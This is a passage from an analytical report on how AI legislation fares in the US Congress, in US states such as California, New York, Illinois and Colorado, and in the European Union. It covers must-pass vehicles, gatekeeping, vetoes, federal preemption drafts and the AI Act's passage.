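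Reconciliation made it easy for Blackburn to force a vote. After the 20 hours of debate, senators can keep offering amendments, and the majority leader can't block votes on them. Her motion to strike the moratorium needed only a simple majority, so four Republicans were enough if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus joined them. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The tally exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to remove the clause once it was clear that he would lose. The House accepted the Senate's version of the bill two days later.

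That autumn supporters turned to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to it, so it could have included an outright ban on state laws, but it needed 60 votes in the Senate and therefore Democratic support. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, looked for a way to add the moratorium, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. Democrats objected, as did Republican governors including Ron DeSantis of Florida. In early December Scalise said the defence bill wasn't the right place for the moratorium, and the negotiators published a final text without it.

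In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union responded that Congress had rejected the policy "not once, but twice" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress voted only the first time. The second time, negotiators left the policy out, so nobody had to take a position on it.

### What the fiscal 2026 defence bill did carry

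The final bill contained several AI provisions that drew little attention. It required intelligence agencies to track the safety, effectiveness and fairness of their AI models, and it prevented agencies from making suppliers alter models to favour particular viewpoints. It also created a Pentagon committee to study systems more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most tasks. No bill directly addressing artificial general intelligence has reached the floor of either chamber.

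A rule on chip exports was dropped from the defense bill in final negotiations, even though the chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee and a Senate majority had supported such a rule. In September 2025 the chair, Roger Wicker, proposed that makers of advanced AI chips offer them to American buyers before selling them to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The Senate passed a bill with a similar priority rule, as LaRoss (2025) reported in *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, and the White House opposed the rule, and the negotiators dropped it. They kept limits on American investment in sensitive Chinese industries, which the Senate Banking Committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025)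 listed among its successes.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

In the House, the first special rule for debating the next year's bill failed and a second passed by three votes, according to Legis1. The House then passed the bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July 2026. Unrelated riders were probably one reason for the narrow margin. They included the SAVE America Act, a Republican elections bill, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

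According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons to preserve commanders' responsibility for force that AI helps to direct. The Pentagon would also have to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, with protection for whistleblowers. Other provisions concern Chinese AI capabilities and espionage against military data centres.

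The Senate had not got as far. Its Armed Services Committee approved a bill by 18 to 9 in June, but the motion to take it up failed on 14 July, getting 50 votes to 46 when it needed 60, as the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026) shows. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) attributed the defeat to Democrats' anger over the war with Iran. None of the reported objections concerned AI, but the bill's AI provisions stalled with the rest of it.

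At about the same time, senators put three chip bills into the manager's amendment to the Senate text. The House text has none of them, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) summarises the three bills.

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to countries such as China for 18 months, and would give Congress a part in later decisions on exports.
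- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. A version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in April would have agencies identify the most important equipment and factories within 90 days, and again each year for five years.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, to make smuggling harder.

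Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the campaign to include the bills. The MATCH Act's sponsors include two Republicans, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. In August, conservative groups wrote to Speaker Johnson and Scalise asking them to keep the bills in the final text. Much of the technology industry opposed the bills, and Semafor reported that the White House did too. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the restrictions would damage the American chip industry.

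Tim Scott endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which has jurisdiction over export controls. At a hearing of that committee the same day, senators of both parties had attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over national security. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills in the defence bill and that only Scott's approval was still needed. If that is right, the chair of a committee that didn't write the defence bill could have kept the chip rules out of it.

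By then the defence bill itself needed another bill to carry it. Thune said it could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on" (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). He proposed joining it to a farm bill and a stopgap spending bill that had to pass by 11 December to avoid a government shutdown. The shell for the package was a House bill, H.R. 2913.

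Members of both parties disliked the plan. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Quote of the Day* that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, feared the extra items would sink the spending deal, and that Johnson preferred a separate vote on defence. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line Republicans, called the combined package a mess and asked for a clean funding bill.

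As of 7 December, neither chamber had passed a final defence bill. Negotiators had finished the weekend without a deal, and the Senate was due to hold a procedural vote that evening (Cohen 2026, *BGOV Budget*). Thune argued there was no time left to pass the bills one by one (Rosenberg 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). House leaders wanted to pass a clean stopgap that week and perhaps take up defence the week after (Political Wire 2026, *Thune Eyes 'Megadeal' as Shutdown Looms*). The House plan would leave the chip bills in the defence bill but remove the threat of a shutdown. That would make it easier for senators unhappy about Iran to vote against the defence bill.

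### Which harms find a vehicle

Military AI gets into a bill that reaches a vote every year, and chip exports have too in each of the last two years. Algorithmic discrimination and consumer harms have no such bill. Adler and Wilkerson's account suggests one reason. The main federal laws against discrimination in hiring, housing and lending are permanent, so no deadline forces Congress to reconsider them when employers start using AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which many consumer bills would rely on, hasn't had a current authorisation since 1998, but Congress funds it through yearly spending laws without renewing that authorisation.

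Sponsors can sometimes get around this by presenting a harm differently, as the first three cases below show.

| Measure | Vehicle | How it fitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Initiative Act, which had NIST write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, including bias | Defence bill for fiscal 2021 | Research and competition with China | Law, after Congress overrode Trump's veto of the bill on other grounds |
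| Ban on data brokers selling Americans' sensitive data to hostile states | Foreign aid package, April 2024 | National security | Law |
| Policy that AI must not weaken human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Defence bill for fiscal 2025 | Military use | Law, as a statement of policy |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Stopgap spending bill, December 2024 | Part of a wide year-end deal | Leaders dropped it with most other riders after Elon Musk and Trump attacked the deal |

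Of these measures, the data broker ban came closest to a binding consumer protection, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. It protects people only when the buyer is in, or controlled by, a country such as China or Russia. A general privacy bill that would have covered other buyers failed the same year.

The deepfake ban is the best counterexample, because it addressed a harm to individuals and still got into a must-pass bill. It was dropped from that bill for reasons unrelated to deepfakes, then passed on its own four months later. This suggests that a popular measure may not need a must-pass bill. A measure with strong opponents, such as the 2025 chip rule, can be dropped from one.

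The choice of bill also limits whom a rule covers. In July 2026 the House passed a defence bill that would make the Pentagon collect reports of its own AI incidents. The same month Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents more broadly, but it went no further. The Pentagon's programme was part of a bill that leaders had to schedule and Warner's proposal was not, though members may well also care more about military accidents than commercial ones.

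## US states: spending committees, governors and federal preemption

States kept passing AI laws while Congress argued about overriding them. Colorado enacted a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had laws on catastrophic risk. AI bills usually fail, even though most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's sixty-vote threshold and one party often controls both chambers and the governorship. In 2025, 9.5% of the bills affecting how companies develop or use AI passed, according to a Future of Privacy Forum count cited in Pluribus News' *State lawmakers gear up for AI regulation battles in ‘26* (2025).

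### Short sessions and the suspense file

Most state legislatures are part-time. Virginia's 2025 session lasted 46 days, and the Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years. Many states also have a crossover deadline, the date by which a bill must have passed the chamber where it started. In Georgia that is the 28th of the session's 40 working days. A committee chair who dislikes a bill can block it by waiting for the deadline, and the sponsor has to try again the next year.

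California's legislature sits for most of the year and lets bills carry over within a two-year session, so time is less of a problem there, and cost is a bigger one. Any bill that would cost money goes to an appropriations committee in each house. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* require it to put a bill on the suspense file, a list of bills awaiting a decision, if the bill would cost the state's general fund or private funds $50,000 or more in any year, or special funds $150,000 or more. The committee has to count the cost even if new revenue would cover it. Hiring one civil servant could cost more than $50,000, so most bills that give an agency new work are likely to go on the file.

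Each May and August, the committees announce which bills will move forward. Sabalow's *California Lawmakers Quietly Sideline Bills in Secretive Suspense Process* reports that in April 2025 the Assembly's committee put 82 bills on the suspense file in under two minutes. The previous summer, the two committees had stopped about a third of the 830 bills on the file. The Senate committee announces only the bills it will vote on and takes no action on the rest, according to California Globe, so a held bill dies without a recorded vote. Only 25 of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session failed because a majority voted no.

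Lorena Gonzalez, a former chair of the Assembly committee, told Sabalow that the chairs of other committees would bring her lists of bills they wanted dead but had not stopped in their own committees. She denied that the process is secretive, saying that anyone can read the committee's cost estimates. But the estimates don't explain why a cheap bill was held and an expensive one released. Chairs can face retaliation for these decisions even without a recorded vote. Mike Gatto, another former chair, said that one colleague whose bill he had stopped targeted him in his re-election campaign, and that another killed one of his bills in a different committee.

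The governor may have some influence at this stage too. The state's Department of Finance estimates what bills would cost, and in 2024 some Democrats accused Gavin Newsom's administration of inflating the figures for health bills it disliked. The administration said its estimates were accurate.

In May 2023, California's Assembly Appropriations Committee stopped AB 331, an early bill on algorithmic discrimination, by holding it on the suspense file. The bill, proposed by Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required bias assessments of automated decision tools. Her 2024 version, AB 2930, passed both appropriations committees after amendments limited it to employment, but the Senate never held a final vote on it.

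### Testing gatekeeping rules across the states

State chambers have different rules, so they offer a better test of gatekeeping than Congress alone. In some, a committee must hear or report every bill it receives, while in others it can let a bill die. In *Legislative Organization and the Second Face of Power* (2013), Sarah Anzia and Molly Jackman recorded whether each chamber's committees could refuse to hear or report a bill and whether its majority leaders controlled the floor calendar. They found that where committees or leaders could block bills, the majority party had a lower roll rate, meaning that bills less often passed over the opposition of most of its members.

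The result agrees with the Colorado study of the GAVEL rules, but it is weaker evidence. This is because a united majority may be more likely to write strong gatekeeping rules, and it would have few rolls even without them.

Roll rates also miss most of the conflict over AI in Democratic states. Bauer-Kahan's bill died in a committee that her own party controlled, and the main opponents of several later bills were governors from the sponsor's party. Such bills don't count as rolls or as defeats for the minority. These cases suggest that gatekeeping can settle disputes within a party as well as protect it from its opponents.

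### Catastrophic risk: from SB 1047 to Illinois

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, the first major state bill on catastrophic AI risk. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm.

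The Assembly Appropriations Committee released SB 1047 from the suspense file in August 2024 with major amendments. These removed a proposed state agency for frontier models, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Dropping the agency saved the state money, but the other changes had little to do with the budget. Wiener accepted them partly to answer objections from AI companies, so the committee stage was used to negotiate the bill as much as to screen it.

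Both houses passed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. Democrats held more than the two-thirds of seats needed to override him, but California legislators haven't overridden a governor since about 1980, so in practice a veto is almost always final.

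Newsom then commissioned a group of experts to report on frontier AI policy. Their June 2025 report stressed transparency and proposed testing by independent evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In the earlier model of veto bargaining, a proposer has to guess what the vetoer will accept. The veto message and the report gave Wiener a fairly good idea of what Newsom would accept. His next bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protected whistleblowers, and it had no shutdown requirement. The bill gained a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 but lost it before final passage. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

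Newsom made a similar choice on chatbots and children that October, when he signed SB 243, which set safeguards for companion chatbots, and vetoed the stricter AB 1064.

In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it early the next year, so a governor can use the threat of a veto to negotiate new text. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December in return for amendments that removed this bar and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers still have to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and the deal added a state office to oversee them. The final law also lacks the first draft's requirement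 that developers hire outside evaluators.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It requires the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. CSIS compared the final texts, and the table shows what happened to four ideas from SB 1047.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act as signed (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) |
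|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Required | Developers say whether they used one | Developers say whether they used one | Required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No | No | No |

Audits may have survived in Illinois because the large developers already had to publish plans under the California and New York laws, so SB 315 added less than it would have without them. Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse the bill, according to Lau and colleagues. Views of the risk had also changed. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. These explanations are hard to separate because Illinois acted after both the other states' laws and the change in views.

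CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while milder ones close to what companies already did became law. Procedure explains where most of the cuts happened, and in California and New York the governor's consent decided the outcome. But procedure doesn't explain why governors wanted weaker bills than their legislatures did. A governor is more likely than a single legislator to be blamed if a company moves jobs elsewhere, and may also hear more from the industry.

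### Discrimination: Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, requires developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. A veto would have been the simplest way to block it, and once he signed, opponents needed new legislation to change it.

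An attempt to rewrite the act failed in May 2025. Polis called a special session that August, mainly to address a budget shortfall, and put the AI law on its agenda. In Colorado a special session can consider only the subjects the governor names, so Polis had a form of positive agenda power that he lacks in a regular session. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the act's main sponsor, offered a revision, but the sides could not agree on what to cut. Legislators removed everything from his bill except a new start date, 30 June 2026. The act's other provisions were unchanged, and its opponents gained another regular session to revise it before it took effect.

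Virginia's legislature passed a narrower bill, HB 2094, by small margins in February 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it the next month, arguing that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and that the bill would burden smaller companies. Democrats held only 51 of 100 House seats and 21 of 40 Senate seats, so they had no realistic chance of an override. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, succeeded Youngkin in January 2026, but the number of votes needed to override a veto stayed the same.

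Connecticut's governor twice stopped an AI bill without vetoing it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator, got a broad AI bill through the Senate in 2024 and again in 2025. Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, opposed it, and House leaders never called a vote. This let representatives avoid taking a position and Lamont avoid rejecting a bill from his own party. For 2026 Maroney planned what he described to Pluribus News as "a pragmatic approach", concentrating on hiring and dropping most of the other private-sector rules.

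The New York AI Act, which would have required outside audits of high-risk systems, passed one house in 2025 and died in the other. In Texas, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, first proposed a bill similar to Colorado's, but the version that became law in June 2025 bans only AI developed or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A biased hiring tool made and used without that intent would be legal under that law, though it could still violate others.

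Governors of both parties resisted the discrimination bills, so party control does not explain the bills' difficulties well. The number of companies affected is probably a better explanation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put most of their duties on a few very large developers, while a law on hiring or lending tools also covers the employers and banks that use them. Every legislative district has employers and banks, so they are better placed than a San Francisco AI developer to lobby the governor of Connecticut or Virginia.

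### How state laws change the bargaining in Congress

State laws give companies a reason to want a federal law. A company that opposes regulation would otherwise be content for Congress to do nothing, but state laws mean that it must then comply with several sets of rules, which may change every year. The Carnegie Endowment warned that very different state approaches to frontier AI could create a patchwork of rules like this.

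In the earlier example of a contested harm, the default was at 10 on the strictness scale, the Senate pivot at 30 and the president at 15, so Congress could pass only something between 10 and 20. Now suppose that state laws raise the level of protection to 25 across the country, because companies tend to apply big states' rules everywhere, and that the president dislikes the patchwork of state laws as much as a 15-point move away from his ideal.

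- The default of 25 is 10 points from the president's ideal, and the patchwork adds 15, so he will now accept a single national law as strict as 40.
- The Senate pivot doesn't mind the patchwork and prefers anything between 25 and 35 to the state laws.
- The median member, at 50, accepts anything from 25 to 75.

The win set moves from 10–20 to 25–35. A federal law at 20 used to be the strictest that could pass, but it is now too weak to pass because it would replace stronger state rules. The setter at 100 can now get 35 instead of 20. The gatekeeper at 5, who used to propose nothing, will propose a national law at 25 if they dislike the patchwork of state laws as much as the president does. That law would be as strict as the state laws but uniform across the country.

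The example leaves out an option companies would prefer, which is to cancel the state laws without replacing them. The 2025 moratorium would have let them do that, and its defeat made accepting federal rules in exchange for preemption more attractive by comparison. The patchwork may also hurt companies by less than 15 points, since the frontier laws are fairly similar and stay close to what companies already do. OpenAI has tried to reduce the differences further through what it calls "reverse federalism", a strategy of getting states to adopt a common baseline. If it succeeds, companies will have less need of Congress. Anthropic has supported stronger state bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, according to Lau and colleagues.

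Jay Obernolte's record fits the model reasonably well. He supported the 2025 moratorium and a year later sponsored a bill that combined preemption with audits and incident reporting. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, said that "everyone hates" the bill because it is a real bipartisan compromise.

### The December 2025 executive order

After Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill, Donald Trump tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. The order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. It also called for a proposal that Congress could enact. A president can't preempt state law alone, so the order mainly makes it riskier and more expensive for states to legislate.

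The order criticised Colorado's act by name and directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain how existing law on deception applies to AI. Lau and colleagues reported that in July 2026 the commission proposed a policy statement warning that companies could break federal law by designing chatbots to avoid discriminatory outputs. The statement cited Colorado's law as one that might expose companies to that liability. A company could then be sued for complying with a state law and penalised for ignoring it. But a policy statement isn't a statute, and courts could reject the commission's reading.

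The White House also put direct pressure on Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). For a Republican legislator, the president's opposition can work like an additional veto. Not every Republican governor has been persuaded. Like Ron DeSantis, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had opposed the renewed push for preemption in late 2025, as IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* reported. Democratic governors had less reason to give way, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in the same month that the president issued the order.

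The framework the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a light national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

### Preemption in exchange for federal duties

The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026, offered more in return for preemption. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, sorts state laws by what would happen to them under the draft.

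| Treatment under the June draft | State laws |
|---|---|
| Becomes a national standard, which states help to enforce | SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 |
| Overridden | California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data; part of California's SB 942, on watermarking AI-generated content |
| Kept | Rules on the use of AI systems; general laws on civil rights, privacy, labour and product liability |

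The first two rows differ less than they appear to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the bill does not distinguish between "federalising" a state law and preempting it. The practical difference was that the draft would replace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 with similar federal duties, but offered only voluntary standards for watermarking.

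Safety groups objected to the draft. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the "current floor" for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought its federal rules didn't justify preempting state laws.

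The three-year limit was meant to answer some of this criticism. Trahan's office said it would force Congress to stay engaged. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the draft's main transparency and verification duties would also expire after three years. If Congress then did nothing, companies would lose the national standard and face state laws again, which would give them a reason to accept stricter federal rules in a renewal. Companies would be in a stronger position if the duties expired but preemption did not.

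In July the FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption but dropped the time limit. Rep. Lori Trahan's office published the text as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). It bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers on three subjects, all of them limited to catastrophic risk:

- disclosure of developers' safety practices, test results and model capabilities
- outside audits and verification
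- incident reporting.

States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and to enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The revised FRONTIER Act overrode state law only where it offered a federal replacement, so it no longer threatened Colorado's discrimination law or California's training-data law. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

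The lack of an end date would make the loss of state authority harder to undo, because preemption would last until Congress repealed it, which would normally take sixty votes in the Senate. State duties could also lapse before the federal standards were ready. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, but the preemption clause has no start date of its own.

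According to the bill's official summary, the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which made it past state governors. It covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, so the provisions governors rejected seem to fall largely outside it. Those include SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and the first RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models. Courts might read the clause more broadly, but as worded, states could still pass the strict kinds of law that have failed so far, while losing the power to improve the mild ones.

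By November 2026 Trahan was revising her bill for the new Congress so that stronger state laws would stay in force. This change should please the groups that opposed the June draft, and Democrats will control both chambers. But companies would still face different state rules above the federal minimum, and a single national standard is much of what they and their Republican allies want from a federal law. Ted Cruz said in September that federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws. In the earlier three-bloc example, a safety bill without preemption lost to no bill because the industry bloc and the defenders of the states both voted against it. Keeping strong state laws might win over some of those defenders, but Trahan would still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

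## The European Union: one proposer and many vetoes

Trahan can introduce her revised bill in January, but in the EU normally only the European Commission can propose a law. The Commission has one commissioner from each of the 27 member countries. The European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and the Council, where ministers from the national governments vote, must then agree on the text. If the Commission proposes nothing on an AI harm, Parliament and the Council can act on it only by adding it to a proposal on a related subject. In 2026 they did this with a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people.

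### Who can ask for a law

Under the EU treaties, only the Commission can propose laws, with a few exceptions. For example, a quarter of the member governments can propose a law on police cooperation. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all members of Parliament, currently 361, can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission can refuse but has to give its reasons. The Council can make a similar request, and so can a million citizens who sign a petition.

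On 20 October 2020 Parliament used Article 225 to request a law on AI ethics, by 559 votes to 44, and rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm, by 626 to 25. The Commission proposed the AI Act six months later, but it had published plans for such a law in February 2020, so the ethics request probably made little difference. Parliament may have had more influence in July 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen needed its votes to become Commission president. She promised AI legislation and won with nine votes more than she needed.

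Parliament has continued to ask the Commission for laws. In November 2025 it voted 483 to 92 to call for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, but this was an ordinary resolution that did not require the Commission to propose a law. In December it used Article 225 to request a law on software that manages workers.

### How a proposal becomes law

In Parliament, the leaders of the political groups settle disputes over which committee handles a proposal. The committee then appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position and leads its negotiators. Several committees claimed the AI Act, and the leaders took more than seven months to put the Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees in joint charge. Their rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Giving the Civil Liberties committee a joint role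 probably helped members who wanted tight limits on police use of facial recognition.

The Council approves most laws by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the governments (15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. Abstentions count as votes against.

Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, small teams from both and from the Commission meet in private to agree on one text. The treaties don't mention these meetings, which are called trilogues. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments to the agreed text, but a successful amendment would reopen the deal, so the final vote is close to the yes-or-no choice that a closed rule creates in the US House. The text of the 2026 changes to the AI Act that the European Parliament (2026) adopted carries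 a note that it corresponds to the final law, because Parliament and the Council had already agreed.

### When proposing is an advantage

In *The Institutional Foundations of Intergovernmentalism and Supranationalism in the European Union*, Tsebelis and Garrett model how successive treaties changed the balance between these institutions. In their account, the power to propose is most valuable when governments can accept a proposal more easily than change it.

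A hypothetical Council has seven governments, whose ideal levels of strictness are 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. There is no law yet, five votes can pass one, and the Commission wants the strictest law possible. It needs the vote of the government at 30, which will accept anything up to 60, so it proposes 60. If amending the proposal takes all seven governments, it stays at 60, because the government at 60 already has what it wants. If five governments could amend it, the five at 10 to 50 would do so, because they all prefer 50 to 60. Requiring unanimity for amendments therefore makes the law at least 10 points stricter, as the Commission wants.

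Parliament had only an advisory role under the oldest procedure. From 1987, a "cooperation procedure" gave it more influence over many laws. Tsebelis (1994) argued in *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* that this influence was substantial. If the Commission took up Parliament's amendments, the Council could accept them by qualified majority but change them only unanimously, so Parliament could do what the Commission does in the example.

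Moser (1996), in *The European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter*, objected that Tsebelis's analysis of the procedure was either incomplete or got the rules wrong, and that modelling the procedure as the institutions used it changed the results considerably. Koenig and Poeter (2001) also cite Bernard Steunenberg's finding that the procedure tends to keep existing policy in place, which may limit what Parliament gains.

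AI laws pass under a newer procedure, codecision, in which Parliament and the Council must both approve the text. Tsebelis and Garrett (2000) concluded in *Legislative Politics in the European Union* that the 1997 Amsterdam Treaty's version made Parliament the Council's equal and reduced the Commission's influence. If the two sides can't agree after two readings, a joint committee can write a compromise that the Council may approve by qualified majority even if the Commission objects. Parliament and the Council could therefore replace the Commission's proposal at 60.

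The rules still favour the Council slightly if negotiations reach a second reading. Parliament can adopt its first-reading position by a majority of the votes cast, but at second reading it needs 361 votes to change or reject the Council's text, so each absent member in effect helps the Council. This gives Parliament a reason to settle early, as it did on both AI laws.

The Commission also gains power after a law passes, because the more institutions must agree to change a law, the harder it is for them to overrule the Commission's reading of it. The AI Act leaves much to the Commission, including the power to change the computing threshold above which a model falls under the strictest rules.

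### The AI Act, harm by harm

The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and restricted police use of live facial recognition. It listed others as "high-risk", including hiring, lending, education and border control, and required companies to test those systems, document them and keep them under human oversight. Algorithmic discrimination was therefore central to the act from the beginning. No legislator had to get it onto a committee's agenda or secure a separate vote on it, as the sponsors of the Algorithmic Accountability Act had to in Congress.

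The table follows six harms from the proposal to the law that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024.

| Harm | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act as adopted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Duties for high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending | The same, with an assessment of effects on rights by some users, such as public bodies and lenders |
| Intimate-image deepfakes | Labels on deepfakes | Labels on deepfakes |
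| Chatbots and minors | Notice that the user is talking to AI; ban on harmful exploitation of a person's age | Much the same |
| Military use | Excluded | Excluded, along with national security |
| Energy costs of data centres | Voluntary codes on sustainability | Developers of general-purpose models must document energy use |
| Catastrophic risk | No specific rules | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most capable models |

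The biggest change, in the last row, concerns general-purpose models. The Commission's proposal did not mention them, and because they can do many tasks, they don't fit a law that sorts systems by use. In late 2021 the Slovenian government, then holding the Council's rotating presidency, suggested leaving them mostly outside the act. The French presidency reversed this in 2022, and the governments' joint position of 6 December that year would have applied some of the high-risk duties to them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so the governments had taken up the subject before most voters had heard of it. On 14 June 2023 Parliament went further, voting 499 to 28 for specific duties on the models behind products like ChatGPT.

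In November 2023, during the trilogues, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The three countries held about 47% of the EU's population, well above the 35% needed to block a law, but they were one government short of the required four and could reasonably expect to find another. Parliament, however, refused to accept an act without rules for these models, and its members faced an election in June 2024.

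The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and respect copyright law. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose such a risk; this threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. France and Germany still had doubts in January, but all 27 governments' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. Parliament passed it by 523 to 46 on 13 March, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024.

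The slow procedure seems to have helped rules on catastrophic risk get into the act. If the institutions had agreed in 2022, the law might have contained few rules on frontier models, and only the Commission could have proposed adding more later.

The EU's limited powers partly explain why the AI Act leaves out military AI. The act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers the single market, and the treaties leave national security to each member country. The EU also can't pass ordinary laws on foreign and defence policy, which has its own procedures. Parliament could therefore only call for a ban on autonomous weapons, as it did in September 2018 by 566 votes to 47.

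Governments also wanted military and national security systems excluded. The Commission's proposal left out purely military systems, and the Council extended the exclusion to national security, a term that governments can interpret broadly. Article 2(3) of the act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that the police also use for ordinary law enforcement is still covered.

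### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

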